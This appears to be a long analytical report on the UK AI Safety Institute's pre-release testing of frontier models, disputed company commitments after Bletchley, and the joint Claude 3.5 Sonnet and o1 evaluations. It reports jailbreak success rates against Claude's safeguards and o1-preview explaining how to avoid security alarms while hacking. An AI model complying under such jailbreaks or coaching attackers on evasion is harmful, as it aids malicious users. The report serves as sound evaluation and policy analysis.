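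On 6 March the testers find a prompt that gets past 24 of the 30 refusals and produces 20 correct answers. This raises the model's score to at least 75, a serious finding, and they tell the company. On 8 March the company replaces the model with a second version, on which the same prompt gets past only 2 of the 30 refusals. The company may have strengthened the safeguards generally or only trained the model to resist that prompt. The testers look for another way past the safeguards until 12 March, find none, and write their report. The next day the company adds a web search tool, and on 15 March it launches this third version.

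AISI's tests show that the first version had more biological knowledge than any model on sale, and that one attack mostly fails against the second version. They don't establish that the second version would withstand an attacker who had a month to work on it. AISI has no results for the version the public is using, which web search might make more useful to an attacker, but the company could still truthfully announce that AISI had tested its model before launch.

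Better terms would have helped the testers more than extra days. If they had received a helpful-only version on 1 March, they would have had their biology score by 4 March and could have spent the rest of the time testing the safeguards. If the company had also promised to make no changes after 8 March, or to allow a retest, the report would have covered the model people actually used. An extra fortnight would have helped much less if the company had kept changing the model throughout.

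### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute made the same point about changing models, and warned of a "bait-and-switch" in which a company gives AISI one version and the public another. After speaking to dozens of people who worked on evaluations, its researchers concluded that evaluations were of some use for exploring what a model could do, but were not enough to determine whether it was safe.

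They gave two other reasons. A developer can game a test by training its model on the questions or by choosing tests it expects the model to pass. Safety also depends on how people use a product, so testing GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app that another company builds on it. The institute contrasted this with medicines, which regulators can judge because they know fairly well what a drug is for and who will take it.

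AISI could partly answer the first of these objections, because it chose its own tests and kept many of its questions private. It largely accepted the objection about use. Three days later, Hogarth wrote in AISI's progress report that many risks would come from the setting in which people deployed a model. But the setting matters less for the dangers AISI had put first, since working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whichever app they come from.

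The Ada Lovelace Institute's larger complaint was that AISI had too little power. AISI could usually test a model only through an interface, and it could not inspect the training data or stop a release. The Institute thought testing was not meaningful without the power to approve models before sale. It wanted a law that would let AISI and other regulators block models that appeared too unsafe, and would require companies to give them access to models and training data as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. It thought this might cost more than £100 million a year, which the industry could help to pay through fees.

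This seems too strong. A developer that learns of a weak safeguard can fix it without being ordered to, and a government that learns what the next models can do has time to prepare. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) made both points in its defence, and repeated the government's earlier argument for an independent check on developers. But the public has had to take most of these benefits on trust. TIME found that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them.

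The critics' case also has some tension in it. If evaluations cannot establish that a model is safe, a regulator could not use them to approve one, but it could still be given the power to block a release when they show that a model is dangerous. Irving's view of the science fits this narrower power. He told TIME that evaluations could not confidently rule out every risk, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had.

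The voluntary arrangement may also have affected how AISI treated the companies, since needing access to a company's next model gave it a reason to be gentle about the current one. After the dispute over weights, officials had concluded that it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and lose access. Irving said that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime".

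## The April 2024 report of withheld models and the argument over a broken promise

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their newest models before release. The Financial Times had reported in February that the companies wanted clearer terms for the tests, but Politico's article suggested that most of the leading developers were not handing over models at all. Many readers concluded that the companies had broken a promise made at Bletchley Park, though some people who then looked for the promise had trouble finding it.

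### What Politico reported about each company

Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four unnamed people "close to the matter" said that neither company had given AISI access for testing. Both companies could in principle still have provided access before release.

The claim about Anthropic was more serious because the company had already released its Claude 3 models in March. Politico reported that Anthropic had "yet to allow" AISI to test its models before release. In its newsletter coverage of the article, the Center for AI Safety called Claude 3 the most powerful language model then available to the public, so AISI had apparently missed the model it would most have wanted to see. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico on the record that the company was working with AISI on how testing before deployment might work. His statement suggests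 that no such process existed yet, though it does not confirm that AISI never saw Claude 3 early.

Google DeepMind was the exception. It had let AISI test its Gemini model before release, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary of Politico's article, and TIME later reported the same about Gemini Ultra. The company's London headquarters may have helped, since its staff could easily meet the testers. It was also the only company on the Bletchley list for which Britain could plausibly claim to be the home government.

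Politico's count of one company out of four leaves out Amazon Web Services, Inflection, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, which all took part in the Bletchley session. Even if the count was right about those four developers, it did not show how many of the participants were cooperating.

### The companies' reasons

Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". British officials partly agreed with him. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the summit, told MPs six days after it ended that the agreements on access were "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security involved (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Still, Google DeepMind had found a way to provide access, and Anthropic had nine months to find one between the June 2023 promise and the release of Claude 3.

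Meta gave a different reason. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute.

Clegg's position was closer to the Bletchley statement than his critics seem to have noticed. The statement gave the home government the leading role in testing, and Meta develops its models mainly in the United States. The Center for AI Safety objected that the United States had signed an agreement with Britain on joint testing. But that agreement, announced on 2 April, offered less than the Center implied. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the two countries' institutes planned at least one joint test, on a model that was already public.

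Clegg's argument is weak because a relationship with the American institute does not mean that the institute tested the model. If the American testers did not examine Meta's model before launch either, no government had checked it. This matters more for Meta than for its rivals because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. Clifford had told MPs that if a company was going to release an open model, testers would need the full model, which is much more access than a chatbot login provides.

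Other people at the companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their launches, according to the Center for AI Safety. Clifford, one of the agreement's main defenders, had anticipated the concern about delays. Within a week of the summit, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had no significant rival selling a similar chatbot. By November 2023 it had several, so a company might want to avoid its obligations under the agreement rather than delay selling a new model.

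### How well the article holds up

The most direct evidence against Politico's article is a comment on an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The commenter had heard privately from people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. The commenter added that they could not easily say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

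This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and names nobody, and both groups of insiders had reason to want the article to be wrong, since it made AISI look ineffective and the company look unreliable. But people at AISI would at least know which models they had, and secrecy is a plausible reason for leaving out the details. The comment and the article could also both be right. The commenter described the sharing in the present tense some time after the article came out, so another company may have begun to share a model after Politico's sources spoke.

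AISI's publications do little to settle the matter. In February Hogarth wrote of tests on models from "leading AI companies", but in May he wrote only that AISI had tested "a frontier model" before deployment. That model could have been Gemini, which would fit Politico's account.

The AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* says that the results AISI published in the same month came from tests it had run in April. These results are not evidence for or against a company having given AISI early access. The models were already public, so AISI needed nobody's permission to test them, and an institute with secret results on unreleased models would probably have published the same thing.

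Some months later the AI Safety Institute reported that it had conducted "several pre-deployment tests", and TIME put the number of frontier models tested at three or more. Both counts include tests after April 2024, so neither contradicts Politico's report.

Politico was probably right about Claude 3, given Clark's comments. Its claims about OpenAI and Meta are plausible but depend on unnamed sources. Its claim that only Google DeepMind cooperated is the least certain, because a handful of sources could easily be unaware of a secret test at another company.

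Later writers were often more definite than the evidence allowed. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the "requested" access. Computer Weekly, summarising this criticism a few days later, changed "requested" to "agreed". A company can refuse a request without breaking a promise, so the new wording turned a complaint about weak powers into an accusation of bad faith.

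### The Commons committee and the government's answer

On 17 April 2024, MPs asked Donelan in the House of Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she did not confirm any. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the question in a report published on 28 May, a few weeks before a general election. The committee praised AISI for quickly recruiting an impressive team and thought its tests of public models worthwhile. But it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get unreleased models. It wrote that this, "if true", would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI.

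The committee wanted the government to publish, for each test before deployment:

- the model and the nature of the test
- a summary of the findings
- any changes the developer made as a result
- any changes the developer had declined to make

The committee also asked which models AISI had failed to get, and why. It said the government should name any developer that had refused access and set out the developer's justification. The committee thought such a refusal would break "the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park.

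The committee was surprisingly cautious in writing "reported", because Clifford and Donelan had both told it in person that the companies had signed up. It was less careful elsewhere. Its summary referred to "the promised independent assessment" of future models. It also quoted Clifford's description of what the companies had agreed to but cited the chair's statement as the source, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the companies' promise was in the published text.

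Some press coverage left out the committee's caution. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported as fact that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models and that any refusals had broken the Bletchley agreement.

Labour won the election, and its government published its response on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's report. The response did not name any company that had refused. According to Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, the government said that AISI was working with several developers but that many details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. The government also planned to give AISI a basis in law, to strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Such a law would make AISI more permanent without obliging anyone to give it a model. The government promised to consult separately on the binding requirements it planned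 for developers.

According to the law firm Wiggin, the response said that work was continuing on securing access agreements with developers for tests before and after deployment. Clifford had told MPs in November 2023 that officials were negotiating such agreements with the three companies that had made the June promise. So fourteen months later, the government was still trying to finish at least some of the paperwork for a deal that Sunak had announced as done.

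Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep quiet about a model before its launch, since even the news that AISI has received it would tip off competitors, but it is a much weaker reason afterwards. By January 2025, Claude 3 had been on sale for ten months. The government could have said whether AISI had tested it before release without revealing the findings or exposing anyone's plans.

The government may have had a better reason that it did not give. Public criticism was almost the only penalty for a company that refused access, but if the government had named Anthropic over Claude 3, AISI might have lost the chance to test Claude 4. That risk also meant that a company could refuse access and expect the government to help keep the refusal quiet.

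Ministers have kept to this policy. In October 2025 Narayan said that AISI had tested more than 30 models since its creation, still in voluntary collaboration with developers, but he did not say how many it had tested before release. In January 2026 he was still refusing to name the companies that had given early access.

### The accusation and its amendment

In response to Politico's article, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the episode was a strong signal not to trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. It said future policy should make such commitments legally binding.

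In a comment on the newsletter's online version, a reader suggested that Politico had imagined the commitment, or that the story had changed as people passed it on. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had very probably promised something. The writer cited Sunak's speech and the government's press release, and noted that the companies had not disputed the existence of an agreement in their comments to Politico. In the writer's view, the companies had made a "verbal or handshake agreement" and violated its spirit, but it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments.

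A reader then said the whole agreement might consist of the summit's session on safety testing, which had produced no specific commitments. The writer agreed that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had not violated the agreement. The writer changed the opening paragraph to attribute the commitment to Sunak's announcement and to say that Politico's reporting "suggests" it has fallen through.

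The writer was admirably open about the evidence, but the correction was incomplete. The sentence about not trusting the companies remains a few paragraphs below the amended opening, and it only follows if the companies had made a commitment.

One participant in the forum discussion that produced the second-hand report also thought that critics should hold companies only to commitments they had actually made, because criticizing them for breaking promises they never made would weaken the incentive to keep real ones. Suppose one company declines to promise early access, and another promises it and then withholds the model. If critics accuse both of breaking their word, the first company has gained nothing by being honest about its intentions, and the second has lost little by breaking its promise. The participant added that companies should not be strategically ambiguous about what they have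 promised.

Another participant had heard from many people in AI policy, some of them at AISI, that the companies had made the commitment. This participant thought the two sides might have misunderstood each other, but argued that the companies must have known what officials believed and so had a responsibility to correct the belief if it was false. Others replied that nobody has a duty to rebut every rumour, that a company might find it hard to speak up during negotiations, and that it could hardly correct the record without embarrassing the prime minister.

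Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. A company can break a written term, break a spoken promise, or fail to meet an expectation it helped create, and the evidence is different for each.

### A written term

Nobody has produced a written commitment that any of the companies broke. The chair's statement contains no promise to give AISI a model, so withholding one did not breach the statement.

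These companies were able to make written commitments. In July 2023, seven of them accepted a published list of commitments from the White House, which included internal and external attempts to break their models' safeguards. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sixteen developers agreed to eight published commitments on managing severe risks. If the companies had been willing to guarantee AISI early access in November 2023, the British government would have had good reason to publish the guarantee. None was published, which suggests that they were not ready to give one.

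A private contract remains possible. In his evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clifford mentioned "the agreements that we have" with companies, under which the companies did not log the testers' questions for use in future models. Later in the same session he said officials were still negotiating the access agreements. He may have meant an early arrangement for models that were already public, but he did not describe a contract that obliged a company to hand over its next model.

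### A spoken undertaking

The evidence for a spoken promise is better. According to TIME, the companies agreed at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023 to give Sunak's government access to their latest models before release. This is more specific than the "early or priority access" he announced in June. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, also understood the June announcement as a promise of early access to new models.

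Clifford's evidence is the fullest account of what the companies accepted at the summit. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies would work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether all the developers had signed up to give access to their models, Clifford answered that all nine had. He also said that the agreement was not binding and that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

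Clifford's evidence is open to doubt, however. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he told her to read the statement from the summit's second day, which he said showed that they "agree to provide access" for testing before deployment. The statement contains neither "agree" nor "access". Clifford may have remembered a real conversation with the companies and cited the wrong source, or he may have read more into the statement than it contains, in which case his evidence adds nothing to the text.

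In February 2024 a government spokesperson repeated the claim, telling the Financial Times that access before deployment was "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at the summit, China Daily reported. But Clifford, Donelan and the spokesperson all spoke for the same government, which had a political interest in the deal, so their matching accounts are weaker evidence than they would be if one of them had worked for OpenAI.

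Although the missing document counts against there having been a promise, the companies' failure to deny one is some evidence for it. When Politico asked about the tests, Clark said they were difficult and Clegg said Meta dealt mainly with the Americans. Someone who had never promised a test might have said so first. But Politico chose which of their remarks to print, and neither man had much to gain from contradicting Sunak in public.

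On balance, the companies probably did give some spoken undertaking. Whether any of them broke it depends on what they said, and the available versions give different answers for Claude 3:

| Version of the undertaking | Would releasing Claude 3 without a British test break it? |
|---|---|
| "Early or priority access" (Sunak, June 2023) | Not necessarily: priority use of a public model would satisfy it |
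| Access to the latest models before release (TIME's account of May 2023) | Yes, unless the promise covered only some models |
| Work with governments on testing before the next generation is released (Clifford, November 2023) | Yes, unless Anthropic had worked with another government or Claude 3 did not count as the next generation |
| Support for appropriate independent evaluation (the department's written statement, November 2023) | Not if a private group had evaluated it |

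Anthropic may well have broken a spoken promise, but nobody outside the negotiations can establish this without knowing which version is right. The case against OpenAI and Meta was weaker in April 2024, because neither had yet released the models that Politico's sources were talking about, and Meta was not among the three companies covered by the June promise. Accusing either of them was premature, although it might have become fair a few weeks later.

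### A reasonable expectation

The evidence best supports the mildest charge, that the companies let the British government and public expect tests that they then did not allow, at least in Anthropic's case. Sunak announced the agreement with the companies' representatives at the summit. His ministers repeated it to Parliament, and AISI hired staff and prepared evaluations expecting to receive models. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that AISI had not yet evaluated the next generation of models only because they were not ready, which clearly implied that it would evaluate them when they were.

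A company that knew it had promised much less than the prime minister announced had a fairly strong reason to tell the government so, and could have done it privately. Companies need not correct every false story about themselves, but this was a prime minister's announcement about their own conduct, and they benefited from it. They got credit for acting responsibly, and the agreement helped ministers to argue against an early law.

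The expectation was strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made the June promise and then joined the Bletchley session. Meta had a better excuse, because the statement itself directed it to the American government. Google DeepMind largely met the expectation, at least with Gemini.

The government bears much of the responsibility too. Clifford knew in November 2023 that officials had not finished negotiating access with even the three most cooperative companies, and he openly told MPs that any of them could withdraw. Five weeks later Donelan cited the deal to the same committee as proof of the companies' good intentions. If she had asked each company to confirm in one public sentence that AISI would receive its next model before launch, she would have found out which of them were willing to do so.

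## The first published tests before release: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1

Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had not let AISI test its models before release. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months later, it disclosed that AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called the disclosure "a rare move".

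It was less clear what kind of access AISI had. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected in the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that it was as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and because the company described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety measures down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but there was little other evidence at the time.

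The first detailed test reports came at the end of the year. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name on 22 October, and OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December. AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested both models before launch. US AISI had signed access agreements with the two companies in August.

Both models are now old. The *o1* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the model first of 86 at its release but 117th of 240 by June 2026. The scores below describe the frontier of late 2024, and the reports are now mostly useful as a record of how a government test worked.

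### What access the institutes had

US AISI and UK AISI published reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on o1 in December 2024. They disclosed these terms:

| Term | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing period | "Limited", with no dates or length | "Limited", with no dates or length |
| Version | A version from before release | An early version that had trouble using tools |
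| Safeguards | Built-in safeguards on; the American institute also had a version trained not to refuse | Some of the public version's safeguards missing |
| Areas tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Findings shared with the developer | Before release | Before release |
| Findings published | 19 November, 28 days after release | 18 December, 13 days after release |

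In February the companies had asked about the length of the test, among other things, and the institutes still did not publish it. The length affects how reliable the results are. AISI wrote that time constraints were one reason it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities, and both institutes warned that ordinary users, with more time, would probably find ways to get more out of the models.

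The American institute's version of Claude without refusals appears only in an appendix on grading. The institute used it to grade answers to harmful requests, which an ordinary model might have refused to read. The institutes described no tests of what that version could do and no fine-tuning of either model, so the access they reported fell short of the standard AISI had set in October in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

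This probably had little effect on many of the scores, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse a multiple-choice question about a DNA sequence. It would have mattered more for questions about weapons, but the institutes published no results on those.

### How a test worked

In most of the institutes' tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output. The model then chose its next step, and this continued until it finished or ran out of steps.

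Staff tested their software on practice tasks and fixed faults before running the full set. With o1 they had to repeat this because some problems remained after the first full run.

The institutes reported two success rates. Pass@1 is the average success rate over single attempts, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model that solved every task exactly once in ten attempts would have a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@10 of 100%. Pass@10 is more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and can keep trying until it does.

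They also gave a standard error, which estimates how much a score might have differed with another sample of similar tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate and N the number of tasks. The standard error is about 8 percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks, and about 13 for a score of 36% on 14 tasks. Small differences between models on tests with so few tasks are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in ability.

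The institutes compared each new model with models already released. They compared the upgraded Claude with its June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

These were the main results outside biology and safeguards:

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
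|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| AISI hacking tasks, "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (average score) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI software engineering tasks (Pass@1) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI general reasoning tasks (Pass@1) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

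### Biology

The American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The benchmark includes human experts' scores for comparison. The institute chose five of the eight categories: DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. For sequences and cloning, it gave the models the kind of software a biologist would use, because the human experts had tools too.

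The upgraded Claude did worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. o1 matched the experts only on tables, though it came close on sequences. When the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 also matched them on cloning.

When testing o1, the American institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format was inflating the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and scores generally fell. But many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 for the length of a DNA fragment when the correct answer was 379. Strict grading would mark that answer wrong, although it might be good enough for laboratory work.

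These questions reveal little about weapons. In the November report, the institutes acknowledged that the questions covered ordinary research and left out "unequivocally risky activities", such as knowledge of biological weapons. AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but withheld the results.

Withholding the other results is easy to defend, since a detailed account of which dangerous questions a model can answer would help people who want to cause harm. But the best argument for a government tester was its secret knowledge about weapons. The published biology results came from a test that any university could have run, so the public could not judge from them whether that knowledge had added anything.

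### Hacking

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. AISI used 47, of which 32 were private. Its experts graded each task by the skill it required. The levels ranged from a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, through an "apprentice" with one to three years' experience, up to a well-resourced state. Most tasks were at the lowest two levels, and none were at the state level.

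The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. The summary accompanying the November report, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives the upgraded Claude's success rate as 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, Claude's rate was 36%, against 29%. These percentages are less informative than they sound, because each gap is a single task (13 challenges against 14, and five tasks against four).

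o1's result on Cybench is more interesting. It solved 18 challenges, while no other model solved more than 14. The margins of error overlap, but o1 solved everything that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that had defeated all of them. That is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, at least in cryptography. Even so, neither o1 nor any other model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest had taken almost 25 hours.

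The testers learned more by working with the models directly. AISI's staff gave the upgraded Claude hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. One task required it to exploit three flaws in a system. It consistently found two of them, but even with extra hints it could not exploit the one that involved cryptography. On a network task, it found every device and made a correct plan but failed to carry it out. Pass/fail scores don't record this partial success, which a novice might have found useful.

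AISI also reported that when o1-preview recommended a hacking technique, it could warn the user that the technique might set off a security alarm and explain how to avoid setting it off. The scores did not capture this ability. AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, but did not report checking.

According to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American hacking tests by reading the models' transcripts and giving opinions on how realistic the challenges were. A private tester would struggle to get this kind of help. The institutes published the scores but not the experts' comments.

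UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### Software and AI development

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of stronger models, or help someone build a system for a harmful purpose. To measure this ability, the American institute asked the models to improve small AI systems, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting system, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

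The upgraded Claude averaged 57%, with a standard error of 7 points, compared with 46% for the June version. The American institute did not consider the difference statistically significant. o1 scored 48%, almost the same as o1-preview and the upgraded Claude.

AISI used a wider set of tasks, adapting just over half of the task types from METR, the non-profit organisation formerly called ARC Evals. METR estimated that they would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours. Both models did poorly on the longer machine learning tasks. The upgraded Claude solved 5% of these in November, and o1 solved 2% in December.

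o1's scores here are hard to interpret because the early version had faults in the way it used tools. One set of tasks required the model to notice when a tool was giving wrong results and to correct for it. o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while o1-preview, an older model from the same family, managed 73%. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had made its model so much worse at reasoning, so the faults are a more plausible explanation. The institutes adjusted their software to compensate, but warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

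Testing the early version could therefore have led to an underestimate of the public model's abilities. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because the main reason to measure a dangerous ability before launch is to avoid underestimating it.

### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. They used "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

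AISI started with a jailbreak it had already developed against the June version of Claude. With this jailbreak, the June version had complied 98.7% of the time on a public set of harmful requests. AISI did not adapt the jailbreak to the upgraded version, which still complied 77.8% of the time on the first attempt, and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. AISI also checked whether the jailbreak made the model less intelligent, and so less useful to an attacker. Claude's score on difficult science questions barely changed, falling from 60.6% to 60.1%.

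A simple template worked about as well when Claude acted as an agent. It raised Claude's compliance rate on harmful tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, from 12.9% to 84.4%.

The upgraded version was better at resisting another public jailbreak, which worked on 19% of requests within 20 attempts, down from 53% against the June version. But a third jailbreak became more effective, with its success rate within five attempts rising from 36% to 61%.

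The American institute graded how helpful Claude's responses to harmful requests were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% got the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks it tried, at least half scored 4 or 5. AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

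### How much the scores depended on the test

The institutes used the older models again in December, so readers can see how much the same model's score changed between the two reports.

| Model and test | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude, AISI apprentice-level hacking | 36% | 46% |
| Upgraded Claude, improving AI models | 57% | 49% |
| June version of Claude, improving AI models | 46% | 30% |
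| Upgraded Claude, building a fake service to steal passwords for AI models | 20% | 60% |

The institutes had changed the tests in the meantime. In its tests of improving AI models, the American institute raised the limit from 60 messages to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten. Its December table also lists one task fewer. AISI counted 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks in November and 13 in December. The fake service was a single task, so its score depended on few attempts.

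These changes are as large as most of the differences between models. The June version of Claude lost 16 points on a test where it had trailed the upgraded version by only 11. So a reader can compare two models within one report, with caution, but cannot reliably compare a November score with a December one. A government that wanted to set a limit, such as no release above 50%, would first have to specify every detail of the test.

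The reports also show some signs of haste. In December the institutes gave o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, the same as Claude's, in their summary but as 36% in the detailed results. In November they gave two different release dates for Claude. These are minor errors, and the institutes deserve credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find them, whereas in May AISI had not named the models it tested.

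### What the developers did with the results

Both companies received the findings before launch, as the British government had wanted. Neither institute reported that the findings had led a company to fix anything or delay a release.

The tests of ability gave the companies little reason to delay release, because both models were roughly as capable as models already on sale, apart from o1's gains in cryptography.

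The findings on safeguards were worse, but Anthropic still had a decent case for releasing the model. A delay would have protected hardly anyone if attackers could already jailbreak the previous model and the upgraded one knew little more about dangerous subjects. AISI withheld the biology and weapons results needed to judge that case, so only the company and the governments could do so.

Anthropic may also have strengthened the safeguards between the test and the launch. The institutes could have checked by trying the same jailbreaks on the public version of the upgraded Claude, which they used as a comparison model for o1 a few weeks later. They published no safeguard results in December, so nobody outside the company and the institutes can tell whether the warning had any effect.

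Both companies disclosed the tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named the two institutes and METR as outside testers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" but did not include their results. A business deciding on launch day whether to use o1 would have known that two governments had tested it, but could not have learned what they found until 13 days later.

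In December 2025, the UK government made a stronger claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), that AISI was already helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems came into wide use. This may well be true of later tests, but it is not evidence of a fix to either of these models.

### Sixteen models in the first year

UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in November 2024, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. These included models that were already public, which AISI tested regularly to keep track of the field. The report did not say how many models were tested before release. Judging by those that developers or reporters have named, there were at least three: Google's Gemini Ultra and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether o1 is among the 16, because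 the institutes never published the dates of its test.

AISI also wrote that it had carried out "several joint testing exercises" with the American government since April. The two institutes had published one joint report by the end of November and a second in December, so they may have run other joint tests without publishing the results.

AISI's main lesson from the year was that no single test is enough, so it combined automated questions, expert probing and studies with human volunteers. The joint reports relied mostly on automated tests, with some expert probing. In both, the institutes recommended studies with volunteers, longer testing periods and harder tasks for future work.

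AISI also met the milestone in the chair's statement, which was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models. By November 2024 it had its own tests, the software to run them and enough staff to examine several models at once, and it had used all three to test leading models before their launch.

But the milestone was easy to meet, because it required a process and set no number of models. Sunak had said in his speech that AISI would assess the next generation of models before release, and the record on that is less complete. AISI named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on testing their most advanced models, and these three had already promised access in June 2023, five months before the summit. AISI named none of the other six companies at the Bletchley session, and Hersey reported that it still wanted to work with more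 developers, which the government's promised legislation might make easier. The summit may have helped turn the June promise into tests, but there is little public evidence that it had brought in any new companies by the end of 2024.

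## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the question of when a model counts as released

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had let AISI test a model before launch. A year later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before AISI had seen it. Google called the release "experimental", so the argument that followed was partly about when a model counts as "deployed", a word the Bletchley participants had left undefined.

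### From the release to Google's admission

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and published nothing about its safety. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that anyone could use it for free. TIME reported that within days Google had rolled it out to its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

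On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had run its own tests before the release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether Google had submitted the model to AISI or its American counterpart (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release and improve the model, and would publish its safety tests at the production launch.

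Google published a first report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it began calling the model a "preview". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave the model's scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding, along with a few automated checks for harmful content. Google wrote that its evaluations had taken place "prior to release" and listed tests for severe dangers among them, but it gave no results for those tests and mentioned no outside testers.

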